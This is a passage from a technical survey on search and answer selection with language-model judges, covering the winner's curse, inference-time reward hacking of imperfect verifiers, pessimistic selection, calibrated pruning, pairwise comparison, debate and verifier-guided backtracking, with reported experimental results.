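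The better rule therefore depends on which errors are more common among the competing candidates. A little optimism helped UATS, which was most accurate with a cut-off of 0.04 for rescoring uncertain steps. With looser cut-offs, the search spent more of its effort on steps that were wrong.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Among the highest-scoring candidates, overestimates are more common than underestimates, because being overestimated helps a candidate reach the top. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's worth.

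Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for its size. Suppose the candidates' true values have a standard deviation of s, and the errors in their scores are independent with a standard deviation of e. If both are normally distributed, the highest of K scores exceeds the average score by

κ × √(s² + e²),

where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. Only a share s²/(s² + e²) of this lead is real. The table uses s = e = 0.10.

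| Candidates | κ | Lead of the top score | Real part | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

If the candidates are closer together (s = 0.05) and the judge is worse (e = 0.20), only 6% of the lead is real.

Hu and Tang measured how much selection inflates scores in Qwen models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a small set of test items and kept the best one if it beat the current version. With 16 items, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points. The errors in these scores come from the choice of test items, so a larger set reduces them.

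Storing scores adds to the inflation. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) compares searches that store the current best program's score with searches that score it again at every comparison. A stored score can only rise, because a challenger has to beat it, so it tends to preserve lucky results. In one exploratory run with a language model, the stored score overstated true quality by up to three times the gain from using a larger test batch. But in Li's simulations, storing the score led to better programs at every budget, although the run with a language model showed no such advantage within 400 evaluations.

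In the table, the chosen candidate's true value also keeps rising with K, although more slowly than its score. The winner's curse alone makes the top score misleading, but it doesn't make a larger pool harmful. For extra candidates to do harm, the judge must make worse errors on the answers that only a large pool contains.

### When more candidates lead to a worse choice

Suppose an answer at the 80th percentile of the judge's scores is correct 80% of the time, one at the 90th percentile 90% of the time, and so on. The top 5% are an exception. They exploit a blind spot in the judge, and all of them are wrong. The highest-scoring of N answers is then correct with probability

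N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1).

This is 45% for one answer, 62% for four, 39% for 16 and 4% for 64. A pool of 64 almost always contains an answer from the blind spot, and best-of-N selects it.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point where the true reward peaks. They state a theorem that, as N grows, the expected true reward either keeps rising, keeps falling, or changes direction exactly once.

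They state this for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose answers are correct if the judge's score falls between the 37th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and wrong otherwise. Choosing the highest-scoring answer then gives an accuracy of 62% with one sample, 91% with 10, 10% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 100,000. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises, as in the blind-spot example.

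Their remedy is to follow the judge less strictly. Soft best-of-N picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to

e^(λ × score).

At λ = 0 the scores have no influence, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. At the best intermediate λ, score and true reward are uncorrelated among the answers the method would pick, so favouring high scores more strongly gains nothing. The HedgeTune algorithm finds this λ, but it needs a sample of answers with known true rewards.

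Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, using a simulated judge that was wrong only about the top-scoring responses. When it was wrong about the top 5%, tuned soft selection raised the expected true reward by 10% over best-of-N once there were about 50 candidates. They also trained small judges on the preferences of a larger reward model, which stood in for the truth. With some of these judges, the true reward showed the same rise and fall. When a judge's scores disagreed with the larger model's throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the judge.

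### A limit on how far the judge can pull the choice

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) explains the decline without assuming a particular blind spot, only that the judge's root-mean-square error over the generator's ordinary answers is ε. A judge with ε = 0.01 has a small average error, but it could still give a perfect score to a worthless answer that the generator writes only once in 10,000 tries. A pool of 100 answers has about a 1% chance of containing such an answer, and a pool of 10,000 has a 63% chance.

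For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-N loses at most an amount of the order of

C × ln(1/ε)/N + ε√N

compared with an ideal choice. C measures how rarely the generator writes good answers. If 5% of its answers are correct, C is 20. The first term falls as the pool becomes more likely to include a good answer. The second grows as the pool brings in more of the judge's errors, and Huang and colleagues prove that losses of this size can really occur.

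Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, returns each answer with a probability proportional to

(generator's probability of the answer) × max(0, score − t)/β.

The method chooses the threshold t so that the probabilities add up to 1, and never returns an answer that scores below t. The constant β controls how cautious the method is. With β = 0.1 and t above zero, the method returns any given answer at most ten times as often as the generator writes it. It therefore returns the worthless answer at most about once in 1,000 runs, however large the pool is.

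This method's guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. With the right β, the loss is on the order of ε√C, and no method with the same information can guarantee a better rate. But the right β depends on ε and C, which are usually unknown.

The experiments used up to 8,192 answers per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single answer by Phi-3-Mini, and the size of each judge in billions of parameters.

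| Judge | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimistic | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| GEMMA-RM (2) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| ARMO-RM (7) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

On GSM8K, caution helps with the two weaker judges and slightly hurts with the two stronger ones. Many of the differences in these tests are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but kept N at its maximum for best-of-N. They suspect that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to optimal on right-or-wrong tasks.

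### Subtracting a penalty from each answer's score

InferenceTimePessimism applies the same limit to every answer, whether or not the judge is likely to be wrong about it. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider this too conservative, because it also holds back good answers that are slightly unusual. They subtract a separate penalty from each answer's score instead:

score − λ × (prediction error).

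The prediction error comes from a small network that learns to reproduce the judge's internal features on typical answers, so the error is larger for unfamiliar kinds of answer. Reinforcement learning often adds the same error to the reward to encourage curiosity.

Llama-3.2-3B generated the answers and OASST scored them. The small network was trained only on GSM8K problems. The table shows accuracy with 512 candidates, with the best accuracy at any pool size in brackets.

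| Choice by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's score | 71.5% (79.3%) | 8.5% (11.5%) | 1.7% (17.3%) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% (81.3%) | 11.9% (13.6%) | 22.1% (22.9%) |
| Score minus penalty | 81.1% (82.6%) | 10.1% (12.3%) | 11.0% (18.5%) |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, choosing the most typical answer and ignoring the judge works best, so using the judge's score made results worse there. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In the example that Yu, Wu and Block analyse, the penalty demotes an answer that is wrong but also not in the required format. A rule that prefers typical answers will favour correctly formatted ones even if it can't detect sound reasoning.

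A lower bound can also come from the statistical uncertainty in the judge's training. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) selects the answer with the highest lower confidence bound and proves that the loss shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the amount of feedback. Like disagreement among scorers, this bound would miss a mistake that all the feedback shares.

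### Explore with one rule, commit with another

These results all concern the choice among finished answers, and none of them covers UCT. During a tree search, a pessimistic rule would also affect which answers the search finds. The search would keep returning to familiar steps and might never extend the unusual one that leads to the solution. Because a wasted visit uses only a little computing time, while a bad final choice gives a wrong answer, it makes sense to be optimistic when exploring and cautious when choosing the final answer, as long as exploring can turn up new information.

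Yu and colleagues' beam-search experiments fit this view, since taking risks on uncertain steps helped only when the search could keep several solutions. But the experiments measured coverage, so they did not test how to pick one of those solutions.

Search systems use several rules for that last choice. *A Survey on LLM Test-Time Compute via Search* (2025) describes returning the root's most-visited child as standard practice, while *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) describes returning the child with the highest estimated value. These rules usually agree in a long search. UCB keeps the sum of estimated value and bonus roughly equal across branches, so the most-visited branch, which has the smallest bonus, also has the highest estimated value. That branch also has the highest lower bound, which is the estimated value minus the bonus. Choosing by lower bound would therefore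 not have prevented the search from returning the overrated branch B in the earlier example.

The rules differ when the search finds a high-scoring answer late. Suppose 20 completed solutions to the sum-of-squares problem give three different answers. The lower bound here is the average minus 0.5 × √(ln N / n), and the vote weights each solution by its score.

| Answer | Times found | Average score | Lower bound | Share of the vote |
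|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 (correct) | 11 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 53% |
| 79 | 7 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 35% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 12% |

Choosing the highest average score gives 100, while the count, the lower bound and the vote all give 58. But if the generator often omits the factor of 2, the search might find 79 eleven times and 58 only seven times. With the same average scores, those three rules would then all give 79. Only an outside check, such as substituting the values of x and y, would find the right answer.

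*MCTS-RAG* (2025), which combines tree search with document retrieval, chooses its answer by a weighted vote. Each path's weight is the product of the rewards of all its nodes, and an answer's score is its share of the total weight. The product favours short paths: four steps that each score 0.9 give a weight of 0.66, while eight give 0.43. Votes from a tree are also less independent than votes from repeated sampling, because the judge influences which branches produce answers. If the judge steers most visits to a flawed opening, most of the votes will come from paths that start there.

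Choosing the output with the highest score can work well as a final rule when the judge is strong. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that best-of-N selection raised accuracy on two mathematics competitions, from 71.5% to 90.0% on AIME and from 52.0% to 73.3% on HMMT. It also raised accuracy from 23.5% to 33.0% on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of software repair tasks. These gains are relative to the base model, so a majority vote might have achieved part of the gain in mathematics. In tests by Cinquin and colleagues, which used a weaker judge, choosing the highest score beat a majority vote by only 1.3 points.

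The direct evidence for lower bounds comes from the work on penalties, which helped most with weak judges and large pools. There is less evidence for being stricter at every step of a search. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a new version, including one that chose a candidate on half of the test items and confirmed it on the other half. Over whole runs, none beat the simple rule of keeping whichever version scored better. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 items the search had never used removed the average bias from the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

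## How can the scores be improved, or good branches protected from them?

In a Game24 example from Qian and colleagues, the goal is to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, and a search proposes three first moves. Adding 4 and 8 leaves 7, 8 and 12, dividing 8 by 4 leaves 2, 7 and 8, and dividing 8 by 8 leaves 1, 4 and 7. The judge scores these states 82, 80 and 76 out of 100, respectively. Only the last can be solved, since 7 − 1 = 6 and 4 × 6 = 24, so a search that keeps the top two candidates discards the solvable state.

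### Pruning by a calibrated gap

PAC-CF, a filter that Qian and colleagues propose, changes how far a branch may fall behind the leader before the search removes it, but leaves the scores unchanged. The threshold comes from practice problems.

1. The original search runs on each practice problem without the filter. The judge scores every candidate four times, and the search uses the average.
2. After the search ends, a checker marks a candidate as valid if some path below it led to a correct solution.
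3. At every decision point with a valid candidate, the method records the gap between the highest score and the best valid candidate's score. In the puzzle, the gap is 82 − 76 = 6. If a valid candidate leads, the gap is zero.
4. The method keeps the largest gap from each practice problem.
5. It sorts 60 of these gaps and takes the 58th smallest as the threshold.

In later searches, the filter removes a candidate only if its score is below the leader's by more than the threshold.

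Step 5 uses conformal calibration, a statistical method that sets a limit for future errors from past ones. If a new problem comes from the same source as the 60 practice problems, its largest gap is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 61. The chance that it exceeds the 58th-smallest practice gap is therefore at most 3/61, or 4.9%. So with at least 95% probability, the threshold will keep a valid candidate at every decision point of the original search that has one. This guarantee holds however biased the judge is. It also holds if the judge's scores are compressed, because dividing all scores by ten would shrink the gaps and the threshold together.

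When the judge is poor, the threshold has to be wide. On Game24, the thresholds ranged from 20 to 50 points depending on the search method, so the filter would have kept all three states in the puzzle. For LATS on Blocksworld, the threshold was 62.5 points.

### Where the filter helped and where it hurt

Qian and colleagues tested PAC-CF with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 100 Game24 puzzles, 99 Blocksworld problems and 99 problems from GTA, a test of planning with software tools. They added it to five search methods: plain UCT, LATS, ToolChain* (which orders steps by estimated cost), LevinTS (which follows the generator's probabilities) and ToolTree (which has its own pruning rule). The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over the methods. For GTA, it shows the change in a plan-quality score.

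| Requests per problem | Game24 | Blocksworld | GTA | All three | All three, without ToolTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.0 | +3.0 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +0.3 |
| 200 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| 300 | −1.6 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| 500 | −1.8 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +0.2 | −0.9 |

The filter saved about 7% to 10% of the tokens. On Game24 it also lost some solutions, and at 300 and 500 requests the 95% confidence intervals for the loss exclude zero.

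Most of the average gain comes from ToolTree, which already kept a fixed number of top candidates. PAC-CF replaced this cruder rule and raised ToolTree's results by 4.4 points on average. In the other four methods, PAC-CF adds pruning to the existing search, and their average change is negative from 200 requests upwards. A larger budget gives the original search time to reach valid branches with low scores, so pruning those branches probably does more harm.

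On Game24, low scores identified invalid candidates better with some search methods than with others. When Qian and colleagues applied the thresholds to recorded LATS searches, the filter removed 8.2% of all candidates but only 1.5% of the valid ones. With ToolChain*, it removed 12.9% of all candidates and 12.3% of the valid ones, hardly better than removing candidates at random. With LevinTS, it removed 4.6% of all candidates but 7.3% of the valid ones.

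The 95% guarantee covers only the decision points of the original search. Once the filter removes a candidate, the search may reach decision points that the calibration did not cover. Even so, the filter rarely removed every valid candidate. At 100 requests, 461 of 473 Game24 searches and 494 of 495 Blocksworld searches kept at least one valid candidate wherever one was available. The search still has to choose that candidate and complete it correctly.

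Calibration also needs a reliable checker for the practice problems and a new threshold for every combination of judge, search method and task. When Ministral 3 replaced the original judge, the Game24 thresholds rose to between 45 and 85 points.

A few practice problems can determine the threshold. For ToolChain* on Blocksworld with Ministral 3, lowering the target from 95% to 90% meant using the 55th gap instead of the 58th, which cut the threshold from 90 points to 15. At 500 requests, average Blocksworld success was 7.8 points below that of the unfiltered search with the 90% target and 0.4 points below it with the 95% target.

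### Comparing answers in pairs

PAC-CF allows for errors in the judge's scores. Other methods try to improve the scores themselves, and they differ in the kind of error they address.

| Method | Random noise | Persistent bias | Scale distortion | Work for each node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | may reduce it | cancels only what both answers share | removes it, but also hides the size of real differences | a comparison with each earlier answer |
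| Debate | may reduce it | reduces it if an argument exposes the mistake | leaves it | two arguments and a verdict |
| Completion marked by a judge | reduces it if the search averages several | reduces it if mistakes are easier to see at the end | leaves it | a completion and a judgment per sample |
| Completion checked by a program | reduces it if the search averages several | removes it if the check is sound | removes it | a completion and a check per sample |

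A judge may find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to put a number on either. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA-Berry*, use this idea in their search over complete answers. After a small trained model has compared the answers, the search counts how many others each answer beats, either directly or through a chain: if A beats B and B beats C, then A counts as beating C. It ranks the answers by this count and converts the ranks to scores:

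score = 1 − (rank − 1)/(number of answers − 1).

Four answers therefore score 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. This score makes up 90% of a node's value, and comparisons with neighbouring nodes in the tree supply the rest.

Scores based on how the answers rank against each other can't all cluster near the top of the scale. But they are evenly spaced even when the differences in quality are not, so two almost equally good answers score 1 and 0 if they are the only ones. If the judging model prefers longer answers, that preference would still affect every comparison between a long answer and a short one.

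The chains can also spread a mistake. Suppose answers A, B, C and D are listed from best to worst, and the model gets only one comparison wrong, preferring D to A. Every answer then beats every other through some chain, so all four tie, and the search must break the tie with the model's predicted probabilities.

In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers and a 2-billion-parameter model compared them. With 16 iterations, switching from self-evaluation to pairwise comparison raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 81.4% to 96.1%. On AIME 2024, it raised the number solved from 2 to 8 out of 30. But the comparison model had trained on 7.8 million pairs of solutions, which may explain much of the gain.

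The share solved may also be closer to coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, than to the accuracy of a single chosen answer. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the share rises from 30.4% for one attempt to 92.4% with 16 iterations, which would fit a coverage measure. In a separate test with Llama-3-8B on MATH500, the system scored 63.8% by its usual measure and 39.6% by majority vote.

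The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of answers; sixteen answers form 120 pairs. The small model keeps the computation manageable. In a speed test, Zhang and colleagues used 4 graphics processors for the comparisons and 16 for the generator, so judging used a fifth of the hardware.

### Letting judges argue

*ExACT*, the tree search for agents that use websites, tests debate as a source of node values. GPT-4o writes one argument that the current state is promising and another that it isn't, then reads both in a separate call and gives a verdict. The comparison system averages 20 verdicts from a single prompt, which already removes most of the random noise, so any advantage for debate is more likely to come from correcting persistent mistakes.

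| Tasks | Success, average of 20 verdicts | Success, debate | Extra tokens with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified advertisements | 40.2% | 41.0% | 1% |
| Reddit | 25.2% | 28.7% | 33% |
| Shopping | 31.9% | 32.3% | 33% |
| GitLab | 20.9% | 23.5% | 47% |

Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. On the first three sites together, debate raised success on hard tasks from 19.9% to 23.6% but lowered it on easy ones from 50.7% to 49.3%. The paper attributes the loss to overthinking, with the judges trying to avoid problems that didn't exist.

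The same model plays every role, so if it misreads a screenshot, both arguments may start from the same error. This limitation is serious because misunderstanding of pages and product images caused most of the errors found in the paper's manual review of 80 runs.

### Completing solutions and checking them

A step can be scored by completing the solution several times and measuring how often the completions succeed, instead of relying on a model's opinion of the step. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) check each completion against the known answer, which leaves sampling noise as the main source of error. Earlier systems used 16 completions for every step, but this one starts with 6 and adds more where the result is uncertain, up to about 32. Some steps can need far fewer completions than others. With a true value of 0.95, 6 completions give a standard error of 0.09,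 while a step with a true value of 0.50 needs 32 for the same precision.

The method also groups completions by length and by the generator's confidence. The groups cancel out in the final formula, leaving the share of all completions that were correct, so the grouping affects only how many completions the method draws.

The method needs the correct answer, so it can label training data but can't guide a search on a new problem. Ma and colleagues used it to produce about 200,000 examples and trained a PRM on them. With GLM-4-9B as the generator, this PRM reached 76.2% on MATH500, more than the other PRMs they tested. On a new problem, a judge has to mark the completions instead, which helped modestly in Yu and colleagues' beam searches.

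A program can sometimes check an answer without knowing the correct one in advance. Confirming that 4 × (7 − 8/8) equals 24 takes very little computation and avoids the bias of a model judge. The average of several such checks also estimates the true value, so it is already on the right scale. However, running an action doesn't necessarily check whether it helped. *ExACT* clicks and types on the websites, but GPT-4o still judges whether the resulting page is progress. A reliable check also helps repeated sampling, which may be why AB-MCTS beat repeated sampling by only a small margin on programming problems.

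A search can also call its judge less often. In *Semantic Exploration with Adaptive Gating for Efficient Problem Solving with Language Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) first sample ten answers and start a tree search only if the answers differ enough. The search also merges steps with the same meaning. The table shows the results with Llama-3-8B on 400 problems from GSM8K and 400 from ARC, a set of school science questions.

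| Method | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K model calls | ARC accuracy | ARC model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among ten | 84.5% | 10 | 82.3% | 10 |
| RAP | 82.5% | 128 | 81.2% | 197 |
| Merged steps, always searching | 85.0% | 83 | 83.0% | 96 |
| Merged steps, searching only on disagreement | 86.0% | 42 | 84.8% | 46 |

The full method beats RAP with less than a third of the calls. On GSM8K, it solves only six more problems than the majority vote and uses four times as many calls. The search never starts when most of the ten answers share a mistake.

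### Backtracking with an imperfect judge

A language model often becomes likely to make a mistake before the mistake appears in its output. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model resumed generating from just before points where it had gone wrong. It reached a correct result 33% of the time. Going back one token first raised this to 37%, and going back eight raised it to 79%.

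Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, give a rule for when to backtrack and prove that it tolerates a certain kind of judging error. They aim to draw correct answers in the same proportions as the generator would write them. Sampling complete answers and discarding the wrong ones would do this, but it can take exponentially long when correct answers are rare.

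Their main error model allows the judge's score to be wrong by a factor of up to 1 + ε:

V/(1 + ε) ≤ score ≤ (1 + ε)V.

With ε = 0.5, a true value of 0.60 may receive any score from 0.40 to 0.90. The errors can be persistent, but the score of a finished answer must be exact, as it would be with a reliable program check.

The algorithm, VGB, walks up and down the tree. Half the time it stays where it is, which the proof needs for technical reasons. Otherwise it moves at random to the parent or to a child, with these weights:

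- for the parent, the current node's score;
- for each child, the generator's probability of writing that child times the child's score.

Suppose the current node scores 0.90 and its possible next steps average 0.30, weighted by the generator's probabilities. If VGB moves, it goes back with probability 0.90/(0.90 + 0.30), or 75%. If the next steps also average 0.90, it goes back 50% of the time. VGB therefore tends to leave a branch when the next steps score lower than the current node, whereas UCB returns to a branch because it has had few visits.

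The rule works because errors in the intermediate scores cancel. The walk moves to an overrated step too often, but the inflated score also makes it back out of that step too often. In the long run, how often the walk visits a finished answer depends only on the answer's exact final score and the generator's probability of writing it.

Without backtracking, small errors can build up. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which any string of the letters a and b is correct, but the judge overrates every string ending in a by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, a sampler that only moves forward writes the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. This excess is about half a standard deviation in a string of 100 letters, but nearly five in a string of 10,000, which a fair sample would almost never show.

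For a solution of H steps, VGB needs a number of moves on the order of

H² × (1 + ε)⁴ × ln(1/δ),

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors, to bring the distribution of its finished answers within δ of the target. With eight steps and ε = 1, the first two factors alone come to about 1,000. The walk may also stop at an unfinished solution. The theorem guarantees a finished one with a probability of only 1/128 in this case, so the search may need many runs. These are worst-case figures, but they show that the guarantee is of little use at the budgets typical of language-model searches.

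The opening puzzle doesn't satisfy the error model, because the two dead ends have a true value of zero and multiplying zero by any factor can't give a score of 80. VGB still never returns a wrong answer if a program checks the final answers, but the theorem no longer limits how long it might search. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that a limit on the absolute size of the error, like the limit L that Qian and colleagues assume, isn't enough for any efficient method to guarantee useful results in general. When true values are around 0.001, an error of 0.1 can hide every difference between branches.

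A second theorem replaces the strict limit with a limit on the average error over partial solutions that lead to correct answers, and it doesn't need exact final scores. Its guarantee is much weaker: with eight steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, VGB is guaranteed to produce most good answers at least 1/15,360 as often as an ideal sampler would. The number of moves now grows with the fifth power of H.

The experiments are small and mostly compare VGB with other sampling methods, not with UCT. In one, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a simple Python function, and a program checked the finished tests. VGB matched the correct distribution of test lengths better than the forward-only sampler (an error of 70 versus 92), but it was no better on the types of object in the tests. VGB usually needed more computation, except on an artificial task where the judge often detected a bad step only after later ones.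 There, VGB found correct answers faster than the forward-only sampler, and its advantage grew with solution length.
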